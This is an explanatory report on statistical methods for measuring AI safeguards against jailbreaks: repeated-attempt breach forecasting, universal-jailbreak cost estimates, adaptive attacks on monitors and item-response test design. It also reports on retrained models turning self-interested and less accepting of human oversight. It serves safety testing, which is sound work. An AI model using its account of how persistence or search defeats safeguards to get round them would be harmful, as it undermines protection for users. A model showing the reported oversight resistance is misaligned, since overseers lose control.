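Latif and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each version of their reasoning model, collected eight responses per prompt and averaged the eight verdicts. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, keeping all models' responses to each prompt together. Their main retraining method reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. The 95% interval for the drop, from 3.5 to 7.6 points, implies a standard error of about 1.05 points. Treating the 1,600 responses per model as independent would give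 1.17 points, so testing the models on the same prompts improved precision by more than collecting several responses per prompt reduced it.

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per prompt in each arm. When each prompt is run several times, testers can calculate the difference in breach rates for each prompt and the standard error of the average difference. They can also use a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one.

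### Running both arms at the same time

Running the same prompts with and without the safeguard controls only for conditions that are the same in both runs. If the testers run the unprotected chatbot in March and the protected one in May, a change in the model, the server or the judge looks like an effect of the safeguard. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

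The choice of server can affect results. Kaplan tested whether retraining had made two open models more self-interested, less willing to accept human oversight or more compliant with harmful requests. Results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between server instances. A difference that large could hide or imitate the effect of a modest safeguard, so the runs with and without the safeguard should use the same servers over the same period.

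Within that period, the testers should randomize which arm runs first for each prompt. Running all the unprotected trials in the morning and all the protected ones in the afternoon would mix the safeguard's effect with the effects of anything else that changes during the day. Each run also needs a fresh session, because the first run can change the result of the second if the system remembers earlier messages or restricts an account after several suspicious ones. Judges should receive the responses in mixed order, without labels showing which arm produced them.

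Both arms must also use the same settings, and the result applies only to those settings. Kaplan compared a model retrained on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the share of answers without self-interested behaviour differed by 1.2 percentage points, which was not significant. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 percentage points.

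### Testing the system against itself

Latif and colleagues ran their models twice on the same 200 prompts, with one response per prompt and the same recorded settings. A retrained model gave unsafe responses 3.0 percentage points more often than the original in one run and 5.5 points less often in the other. The reversal came mainly from changes in the models' responses, since the judge gave the same verdict all five times on 98.7% of the saved texts it re-scored. With eight responses per prompt, the difference between the two models was 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

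A same-against-same control measures how large such accidental differences are. The testers run the unprotected system twice on every prompt and analyse the results as if the safeguard had been on for one of the runs. The true difference is zero even if the judge is biased, so a clearly nonzero result indicates a fault in the test.

Kaplan ran this control on 40 versions of the two models, with three sets of questions each. The 95% interval excluded zero in 3 of the 120 comparisons, fewer than the six expected by chance. On the questions about self-interest, two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 points. With 80% power, the smallest difference the study could detect was about 3 points for self-interest in a model that rarely misbehaved, but 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, which had only 35 questions.

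The second baseline run also improves the main comparison, because the testers can average the two. For the company, this would lower the standard error from 3.8 to 3.2 points but require 200 more trials. Averaging matters more when several safeguards share one baseline, since an unlucky baseline run makes all of them look better or worse. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) found that the scores of different versions had a correlation of 0.49 when they were all compared with a single baseline run. Using two baseline runs reduced the correlation to 0.12.

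Two identical unprotected runs can't reveal a fault in the code that connects the safeguard. To catch this kind of fault, Kaplan added a version of the model that ran the complete code for a speed-up method, which in theory leaves the distribution of responses unchanged. This version exposed two faults during development that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. A developer could do something similar by sending every message through the classifier and ignoring its verdicts. Any change in the breach rate beyond chance would then come from the surrounding code.

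### Conversations of several turns

Pairing is harder when an attack takes several messages. Once the safeguard changes the chatbot's first reply, a real attacker changes the next message, and the two conversations share only their opening. Responses also diverge, to a lesser extent, without any safeguard. Kaplan ran one model on two machines at a temperature of zero, and its responses diverged after a few hundred tokens (words and word fragments).

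Attack programs that adjust a prompt to the system's replies have the same problem. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated such an attack on the same unprotected model, the correlation between the resulting sets of breaches averaged only 0.62.

Testers can keep the inputs identical by sending a fixed script of messages with and without the safeguard. But the later messages may make little sense after a refusal, and an attacker who follows a script can't look for a way around the safeguard, so the safeguard will probably look stronger than it is.

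Alternatively, the attacker can adapt in both arms, and the testers pair the conversations by their opening request. This is closer to real use, but the opening request predicts the outcome less well than a complete prompt, so pairing saves fewer trials. Human attackers who have tried a request on one version bring what they learned to the other, so it is better to randomly assign different people to the two arms.

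A third method is to save an unprotected conversation up to a certain message and continue it from there with and without the safeguard. The pairing is exact, but the comparison measures only the safeguard's effect from that point on. In actual use, the safeguard might have stopped the conversation earlier.

Testers should score whole conversations, not individual messages. Suppose an unprotected conversation runs for ten replies and a protected one ends after two, with one harmful reply in each. The breach rate per reply is 10% without the safeguard and 50% with it, even though the attacker got one harmful answer in both conversations.

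## Attackers who try many times

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again with the same prompt or a new version of it. Testers repeat prompts to estimate the average breach rate of a single attempt more precisely, but that rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying gets a harmful answer.

Suppose that every request in a test set has an independent 10% chance of a breach on each attempt. An attacker who tries each request 20 times will breach about 88% of them, because the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Now suppose that a tenth of the requests always breach and the rest never do. The single-attempt rate is still 10%, and 20 attempts still breach only 10% of the requests. For any other test set with an average single-attempt rate of 10%, 20 attempts will breach between 10% and 88% of the requests.

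The number of tries an attacker gets per request is the attempt budget, N. If request i has breach probability p_i and attempts are independent, then

attack success rate at N attempts = average over requests of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Measuring this rate directly for 1,000 attempts on 159 requests takes 159,000 trials per version of the system, so testers would rather run 100 attempts per request and extrapolate. Putting each request's observed breach rate into the formula gives too low an answer. A request with a true breach probability of 0.3% has a 74% chance of showing no breaches in 100 attempts. Its calculated breach probability is then zero, although there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

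*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better method called SABER. It assumes that the requests' breach probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and the average breach probability is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, the curve rises steeply as p approaches 0, so many requests almost never breach.

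To find α and β, the testers run each request n times and count its breaches, k. For given values of α and β, the probability of that count is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C counts combinations, as before, and B is the beta function, which statistical software can compute. The testers multiply these probabilities across all requests and pick the α and β that make the product largest. A request with no breaches in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low breach probability, not as proof of a zero one. In simulations with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave almost the same estimates as 1,000.

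The next step is to average (1 − p)^N over the fitted curve, which gives the share of requests that are still unbreached after N attempts. For large N,

unbreached share ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The power of N appears because the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with a breach probability below about 1/N, and near zero a Beta curve contains a share of such requests proportional to (1/N)^α. If α is 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave 32% of the previously unbreached requests. If α is 1, they leave 10%. A larger α therefore means that risk grows faster with the number of attempts, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

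The version of the method that worked best also uses the rate the testers have already measured at n attempts:

unbreached share at N ≈ unbreached share at n × (n/N)^α

The anchored estimator doesn't need β, and the measured rate corrects for some of the mismatch between the Beta curve and the real requests. For example, if 30% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 9.5% should survive 1,000. Solving its formula for N gives the number of attempts needed to breach a chosen share of requests. In this example, breaching 95% would take about 3,600 attempts.

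### How accurate the predictions are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true attack success rates, then drew 100 of those attempts to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive calculation. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

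SABER's advantage was largest when the attack eventually breached most requests but not all of them. In one combination, the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the naive calculation predicted 77.2%. With only 50 attempts per request, SABER's average error in predicting the rate at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 percentage points, against 14.1 for the naive calculation.

An error measured in percentage points can look small because the true rate is close to 100%. In another combination, SABER predicted 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%. The gap was only 2.3 points, but the predicted share of unbreached requests was nearly three times the true share. SABER's estimate was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test. Neither target model was hard to breach, since every true rate at 1,000 attempts was above 72%. With a strong safeguard, most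 requests would show no breaches in 100 attempts, and the fit would depend on a few counts.

The Beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests had breach rates close to 0% or 100%. A Beta curve also implies that every request will breach eventually, which is false if the system always refuses some of them. For example, if half of the requests in a set breach 20% of the time and the rest never do, 50% will have breached after 1,000 attempts. Under a Beta distribution (α = 0.8, β = 7.2) with the same average, 10%, and the same variance, 0.01, 98% would have breached. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a third number to the model for the share of requests that can never breach, but a short test can't easily distinguish "never" from "once in 10,000 attempts".

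The low end of the distribution matters so much because it determines how the average chance of surviving N attempts without a breach declines. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this chance falls exponentially with N for any single request. The average over requests falls more slowly, as a power of N, only because some requests have tiny breach probabilities. Llama 3 8B had no such group of requests in the data, and its success rates did not follow a power law.

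Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a similar Beta fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Researchers often fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measured success rates and extend it. This is unreliable because the points on the line come from the same samples, differ in precision, and may not yet have reached the range where a power law holds. Kazdan and colleagues also give extra attempts to the requests that breach least often, since those determine the rate at large N. In simulations, the extra attempts helped most when a few requests were far more resistant than the others. On real data, they could not separate the benefit of the extra attempts from that of the Beta fit.

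### How the attempt budget changes a safeguard's effect

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the attacker's chance of success depends only on the product pN. If a safeguard halves every breach probability, the attacker can therefore cancel it out by trying twice as often. If it removes 99% of breaches, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

The table shows how this affects a test result. The baseline breach probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, which has a mean of 10%. Both safeguards halve the single-attempt breach rate.

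| Attempts per request | No safeguard | Every breach probability halved | Half of the requests blocked completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 45% | 31% | 23% |
| 100 | 80% | 72% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 91% | 47% |

The safeguard that halves each request's chance of success per attempt prevents half of the breaches at one attempt and about 3% of them at 1,000. In percentage points, its effect rises from 5 to 14 and then falls to 3 as the number of attempts grows. The safeguard that blocks half of the requests prevents half of the breaches at any number of attempts. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish between the two safeguards.

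Repeated attempts don't help an attacker if a classifier recognises a harmful request however it is phrased. But if the classifier's verdict depends on the wording of each prompt or response, every new attempt is another chance to get past it. Testers can find out which is the case by running the same requests many times with the classifier on.

Developers should therefore report a safeguard's effect at a stated attempt budget, and preferably at several. They should base the budget on the attacker they have in mind. If the company suspends an account after 20 suspicious messages, 20 attempts per request is a sensible budget for a casual attacker, though a determined one may open more accounts. Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In the table's example, breaching 80% of requests takes about 100 attempts without the safeguard and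 about 205 with a safeguard that halves every probability. This comparison makes it clear that the safeguard roughly doubles the attempts an attacker needs.

No model is necessary if the testers run at least N attempts per request. If c of n attempts are breaches, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

This is the share of all possible groups of N attempts, chosen from the n, that contain at least one breach. For a request with one breach in 20 attempts, it gives 50% at a budget of ten attempts, while the naive calculation gives 40%.

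Scoring errors also add up over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge that wrongly flags a share f of safe responses will flag at least one of N safe responses with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, if its errors are independent. At a 5% false-flag rate, a safe system would appear to give a harmful response to 64% of requests within 20 attempts. A person should confirm at least one harmful response per request before the testers count it as breached.

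### Forecasting from the most vulnerable prompts

A company with millions of users may receive a huge number of different harmful prompts even if each user sends only one, and a few of those prompts may be far more effective than anything in the test set. If 100,000 prompts each have a breach probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from the prompts with the highest breach probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the prompts by score. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 test prompts,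 they can estimate the breach probability of the worst prompt in 100,000. They can also estimate the share of prompts above a chosen breach probability and the chance of at least one breach in the whole deployment.

The method was tested on automatically written prompts that sought dangerous chemical or biological information from four Claude models and base models. Samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to predict the highest breach probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its estimate was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

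Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a key term. In that test, the forecasts of the highest breach probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

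SABER predicts how many requests a persistent attacker will eventually breach, so its accuracy depends on the prompts least likely to cause a breach, whereas Jones and colleagues predict how bad the worst prompt in a large set will be, which depends on the prompts most likely to cause one. Their forecast is based on only ten prompts, so a different test set could give a different result. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones and that attackers do not adapt to the system. The researchers checked it on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but popular chatbots answer billions of prompts.

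### Attacks that must work every time

Some attackers need a prompt that works reliably, for example because they want to pass it on to other people. For them, what matters is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a prompt with breach probability p. This reverses the earlier comparison. If every prompt breaches 10% of the time, practically none will breach in all ten of ten attempts, whereas 10% of prompts will if a tenth of them always breach and the rest never do.

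In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict in all k evaluations. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rate was 12 to 24 points lower at ten evaluations than at one. It did not fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from the judge's inconsistency and not from the attacks. One attack's success rate over ten evaluations was 32% with the judge at a temperature of 1 and 86% at zero. The test set had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten points.

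Running the judge at temperature zero is a simpler way to remove this noise. To find out whether an attack works reliably, testers need a fresh chatbot response for each of the k attempts.

Testers can also extrapolate the chance that every attempt succeeds, but here the naive calculation overestimates. A prompt that breaches in all five test attempts seems certain to breach in all of the next 60. If its true success rate is 95%, however, the chance of that is only 5%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a combination of up to four Beta distributions and uses it to calculate both the chance of at least one success and the chance of success every time. With ten trials per task, this cut the average error in predicting 60 successes out of 60 from 12.0 points to 4.9. Direct counting was more accurate when testers had already run as many trials as the target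 number. The data came from mathematics and science questions, so the gain may differ for safety tests. With 30 tasks and five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

### The price of a working attack

Attempts cost attackers money, and some researchers account for this in their measures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack less credit the more extra queries it needed. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, is useful for ranking attacks but hard to relate to an attacker's budget.

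Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the cost in dollars. The research organisation FAR.AI published the leaderboard, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It defines a universal jailbreak as one attack method that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of these domains. The estimate assumes an attacker who goes through a pool of candidate methods in random order and stops at the first that qualifies:

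expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests those that pass on 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish a 75% success rate from 85% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If a tenth of candidates pass the screen, the average candidate takes about 18 attempts instead of 103. The formula also gives a higher estimate of the attempts needed when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one cluster of similar methods than several unrelated ones.

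In July 2026 the researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled candidates on each of four models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models the leaderboard gives a lower limit on the cost of $14,200 per domain, which comes from the rule of three and applies only if the pool contains a universal jailbreak. The limit is the same for every model and domain without a success, so it can't show which of the two models is safer.

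The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Without the screening step, the estimates for Grok 4.5 rise from $102–$206 per domain to $719–$954, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. A skilled attacker would pay less than one searching at random. Of 500 candidates that an experienced red teamer put together, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

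The reported costs are probably too high because of judge errors. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the breaches that people identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses. If those misses were spread evenly, a method would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have missed some jailbreaks.

The leaderboard tests finished products, so its costs reflect the model and all its safeguards together. A developer who wants to measure the effect of one safeguard could run the same search with and without it and report both costs. The ratio would show how much more an attacker has to spend because of that safeguard.

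### Does learning from failure help the attacker?

These forecasts all treat attempts as independent, except that some of the leaderboard's attacks include fixed follow-up messages. A real attacker may learn from each refusal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps against monitors that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a language model up to ten turns to get a harmful answer, telling it after each turn whether its prompt had got past the monitor and whether the response was harmful. They ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests.

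The baseline for comparison was how often T independent repeats of the first turn would succeed, calculated from the share of the 20 runs that succeeded on that turn. Averaged over the 100 requests, independent repeats did better than adaptive attacks at every number of turns from two to ten. They still did better after improved instructions raised the attacker's first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. The adaptive attacker did better only when it also saw successful and failed prompts from other runs, and then by a negligible margin.

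The comparison put an observed success rate into the repeat formula, which on average underestimates the result for independent repeats. The true advantage of simple repetition was therefore probably larger than the researchers measured. Testers who want to show that an adaptive attack is better should give a non-adaptive attack the same number of attempts.

The finding applies to one automated attacker with a budget of ten turns. Human experts may learn much more from a refusal, so a forecast based on independent attempts could be too low for them.

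## Choosing prompts by difficulty and discrimination

Prompts at the floor or ceiling are useless for measuring a safeguard, and a prompt of medium difficulty can be nearly as useless if its outcome has little to do with the chatbot's robustness. Item response theory (IRT), the exam-analysis method, uses many test-takers' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how strongly the answer depends on the test-taker's ability. Two research teams applied IRT to safety benchmarks in 2026 and found that, on most of them, a small fraction of the prompts ranked models in nearly the same order as the full set. The method transfers to measuring the effect of a single safeguard only under certain conditions.

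### What makes a prompt informative

Both teams used the two-parameter model. It gives each system a robustness, θ, and each prompt a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance that the system responds safely to the prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the breach probability is 1 − P. When θ equals b, the system responds safely half the time. The discrimination sets how fast that chance changes as θ moves away from b. A system whose θ is one unit above b responds safely 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% of the time if a is 3.

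The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Researchers usually set them so that the models they start from have an average θ of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A system with a θ of 2 is therefore much more robust than the average of those models, but it may still be unsafe.

Testers calibrate a and b by running every prompt on many models and finding the values that best fit the pattern of breaches. They then keep a and b fixed, so for a new system they only have to estimate θ.

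Fisher information measures how much one response narrows down θ. When θ rises by a small amount, P rises by a × P(1 − P) times that amount. The variance of a single response is P(1 − P). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives

information = a² × P(1 − P)

The information from different prompts adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Here are three prompts for a system with a θ of 1:

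| Prompt | a | b | Chance of a safe response | Information | Number of such prompts for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 12 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 | 178 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 98% | 0.07 | 158 |

Only prompt A is worth running on this system. Prompt B has the right difficulty, but its results vary too little with robustness, and prompt C is too easy to resist. The best prompt depends on the system being tested, because for a system with a θ of −1, prompt C's information would be 1.00 and prompt A's only 0.07.

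### Adaptive testing step by step

Testers don't know θ in advance, so they can't tell which prompts suit the system. Computerised adaptive testing solves this by choosing each prompt in the light of the responses so far. Spagliardi and colleagues used a version in which the test starts from the assumption that the system is average, with a θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 around it. After each response, the new estimate is the value of θ that satisfies

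θ = sum over the prompts so far of a × (x − P)

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a breach. Each P depends on θ, so a computer finds the solution by repeated approximation. The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 stands for the starting assumption.

Suppose the pool has prompts of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. The estimate of θ starts at 0, so the most informative prompt has a difficulty of 0. The system responds safely, so the estimate rises to 0.52, with a standard error of 0.75. The next prompt has a difficulty of 0.5, and the system breaches. The estimate falls to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59, so the third prompt would have a difficulty near 0.16. Each well-matched prompt adds nearly 1 to the total information, so ten more after the first two would bring the standard error down to about 0.28. The test stops when the standard error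 is small enough or the budget runs out.

On its own, this rule can keep picking prompts about the same kind of harm. *Computerized Adaptive Testing with mirtCAT*, a tutorial on adaptive testing software, therefore adds a content constraint to the selection. The judge also has to score each response before the next prompt can be sent, so in practice it has to be automated.

### Fixed short tests

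A fixed short test is simpler, because every system gets the same prompts. One way to build it is to sum each prompt's information over all the calibration models and keep the prompts with the highest totals. These prompts tend to cluster around the difficulty that suits most models, so the test measures the weakest and most robust models poorly.

Spagliardi and colleagues also tried adding prompts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Once the test measures the typical model well, a prompt suited to an unusual model reduces that sum more than another prompt suited to the typical model. In a third version, they sorted the prompts into four equal groups by difficulty and drew from each group in turn to guarantee a mix of easy and hard prompts.

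### How many prompts the short tests save

Spagliardi and colleagues compared these methods on six safety benchmarks. They used published results for 77 to 82 models on four of them, and spent about $100 running 29 models on the other two, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. In each trial, they held out ten models at random, calibrated the prompts on the rest, and ranked the ten with a short test. They ran 70 to 100 trials per benchmark and measured the rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order.

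The table gives the number of prompts at which the adaptive test first reached a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation each method achieved with that many prompts.

| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts in the short test | Adaptive | Fixed, lowest standard errors | Fixed, balanced by difficulty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
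| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On the five benchmarks where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it needed at most a fifth of the prompts. The largest reduction was 99.9%, on AIR-Bench 2024.

The method did poorly on the other benchmark, the multiple-choice SafetyBench. The adaptive test had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 questions, whereas a random subset reached it with about 556. On HarmBench, both fixed tests scored exactly 0.90, and random prompts did slightly better than every method in the table. Balancing by difficulty helped most on SafetyBench and lowered the correlation on AIR-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests.

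Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some from the UK AI Security Institute and others independent, sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 models and recorded one response per prompt from each model at temperature zero. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 75% of the models and tested on the rest, and they drew 100 random sets of prompts at every test length for comparison. Their main metric was the error in predicting a model's score on the full benchmark.

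On three benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard), ten adaptively chosen prompts predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The adaptive prompts ranked the models with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97% to 99% fewer prompts than the full benchmarks. With 25 prompts, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

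One of the two studies found a clear benefit from adaptive selection on HarmBench, and the other found none. They used different models, judges and metrics, so the disagreement may be due more to the test conditions than to HarmBench itself.

### Random subsets are hard to beat

Much of the saving comes from running fewer prompts, regardless of how testers choose them. With 38 prompts from AIR-Bench, the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.94, and a random subset reached 0.93. The random subset cuts the cost by 99.3% and needs no calibration.

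Tests of ability show the same pattern. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from 50 questions, on 19 benchmarks. Compared with averaging the results on a random sample, the best IRT-based method reduced error by 29.9%, while fitting a regression on earlier models' results to a random sample reduced it by 37.2%. Selecting the questions therefore mattered less than the statistical model applied afterwards.

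A random subset often works well, but a single draw can be unlucky, and the risk grows as the subset shrinks. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes this drawback as instability.

A short test can also have a high rank correlation and still miss small differences between models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured the smallest gap in accuracy that a short test can consistently detect. With ten questions from MMLU, an IRT-based selection method could separate models 12.5 points apart, while random selection could only separate models 20 points apart. With 500 questions, both could separate models two points apart. The methods had nearly the same rank correlations at sizes between 10 and 100 questions. A developer comparing a chatbot with and without a safeguard cares about the size of the gap, so a correlation of 0.90 across dozens of very different models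 is weak evidence that a short test will be precise enough.

### Discrimination is hard to estimate

Safety benchmarks have thousands of prompts and at most a few hundred models, whereas human exams have perhaps a hundred questions and thousands of test-takers, so a prompt's discrimination is estimated from far fewer test-takers than an exam question's. If every robust model in a small group happens to respond safely to a prompt and every weaker one breaches, the best-fitting curve for that prompt is infinitely steep. Testers who pick the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination are therefore partly picking prompts whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

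Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves and calibrating on each. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. When the researchers regularised the fit by adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones, the prompts kept 68% and 76%. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, even these prompts would provide only about half the information predicted by the first calibration.

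Running the same models again does not solve the problem, because repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's results but add no new models to the sample (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*). Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and warn that the estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings and prompt parameters when the models are few or unevenly distributed.

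Testers can also account for the uncertainty when they compute the result. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Duolingo's English test that averages over the plausible values of each question's parameters, so a poorly calibrated question affects the score less. The method also limits how often any one question appears, because test-takers could otherwise learn it.

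### Safety is more than one ability

Using a single θ assumes that systems differ only in how robust they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by calculating θ for 134 models on each benchmark and looking for common factors in the results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately correlated with it (0.65). A separate analysis of individual prompts found strong evidence against a single factor but less support for the third.

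They then built a fixed 25-prompt test for each of the three factors, using 75 prompts in all, under 2% of the total. Compared with random prompts, these tests had 24% lower error for refusal strictness, 15% lower for truthfulness and only 3% lower for contextual harm.

Combining benchmarks that reward opposite behavior hurts ranking accuracy more than poor prompt selection does. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models score badly on it. When the researchers reversed its score before averaging all eight benchmarks, the ranking from 25 random prompts correlated with the overall ranking at 0.82 instead of 0.65. None of their selection methods improved on random prompts by as much.

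### What carries over to a safeguard

The protected and unprotected versions of a chatbot can be treated as two test-takers, with the safeguard effect as the difference between their θ values. If the safeguard acts like extra robustness, a test with more discriminating prompts needs far fewer trials. Suppose refusal training raises θ by 1.1. On prompts with a discrimination of 1, this cuts the odds of a breach to a third, and a test with separate prompts in each arm needs at least 51 trials per arm. On prompts with a discrimination of 2, the same training cuts the odds to a ninth. At the best difficulty, the breach rate falls from 75% to 25%, and 12 trials per arm are enough.

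This saving depends on the safeguard shifting all prompts along the same scale on which the calibration models differ, which a classifier may not do. Discrimination measures how well a prompt separates one model from another, but a prompt that separates models well may be one the classifier never blocks.

Suppose each of the company's 200 prompts breaches 40% of the time without the classifier, and the classifier blocks every attempt with 60 of them and none with the other 140. The breach rate falls from 40% to 28%, a drop of 12 points. If 20 of the 25 prompts in a short test happen to be ones it blocks, the measured rate falls from 40% to 8%, a drop of 32 points. That is nearly three times the drop on the full set, and running more trials of the same 25 prompts won't correct the error.

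Statisticians call the required condition measurement invariance, which means that the questions must work the same way in every group. Takayama and Shimizu list it among their model's assumptions. A multi-group version of IRT can be used to check it by letting a prompt's parameters differ between groups. Researchers have used this version to compare languages.

The same difficulty arises with antidepressants, which may relieve some symptoms on a questionnaire more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) favours one statistical model for all the responses, because separate analyses of each symptom are hard to interpret and produce false alarms. A safeguard test could also use a single model, with an average effect and a separate deviation for each prompt.

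Estimates can also be biased when an effect varies between test-takers. In a simulation in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025), an IRT-based method recovered a true effect of 2 when the treatment helped everyone equally, but was substantially biased when the effect varied from person to person around the same average. The same problem could arise when a developer adds one safeguard to several models and reports a single effect.

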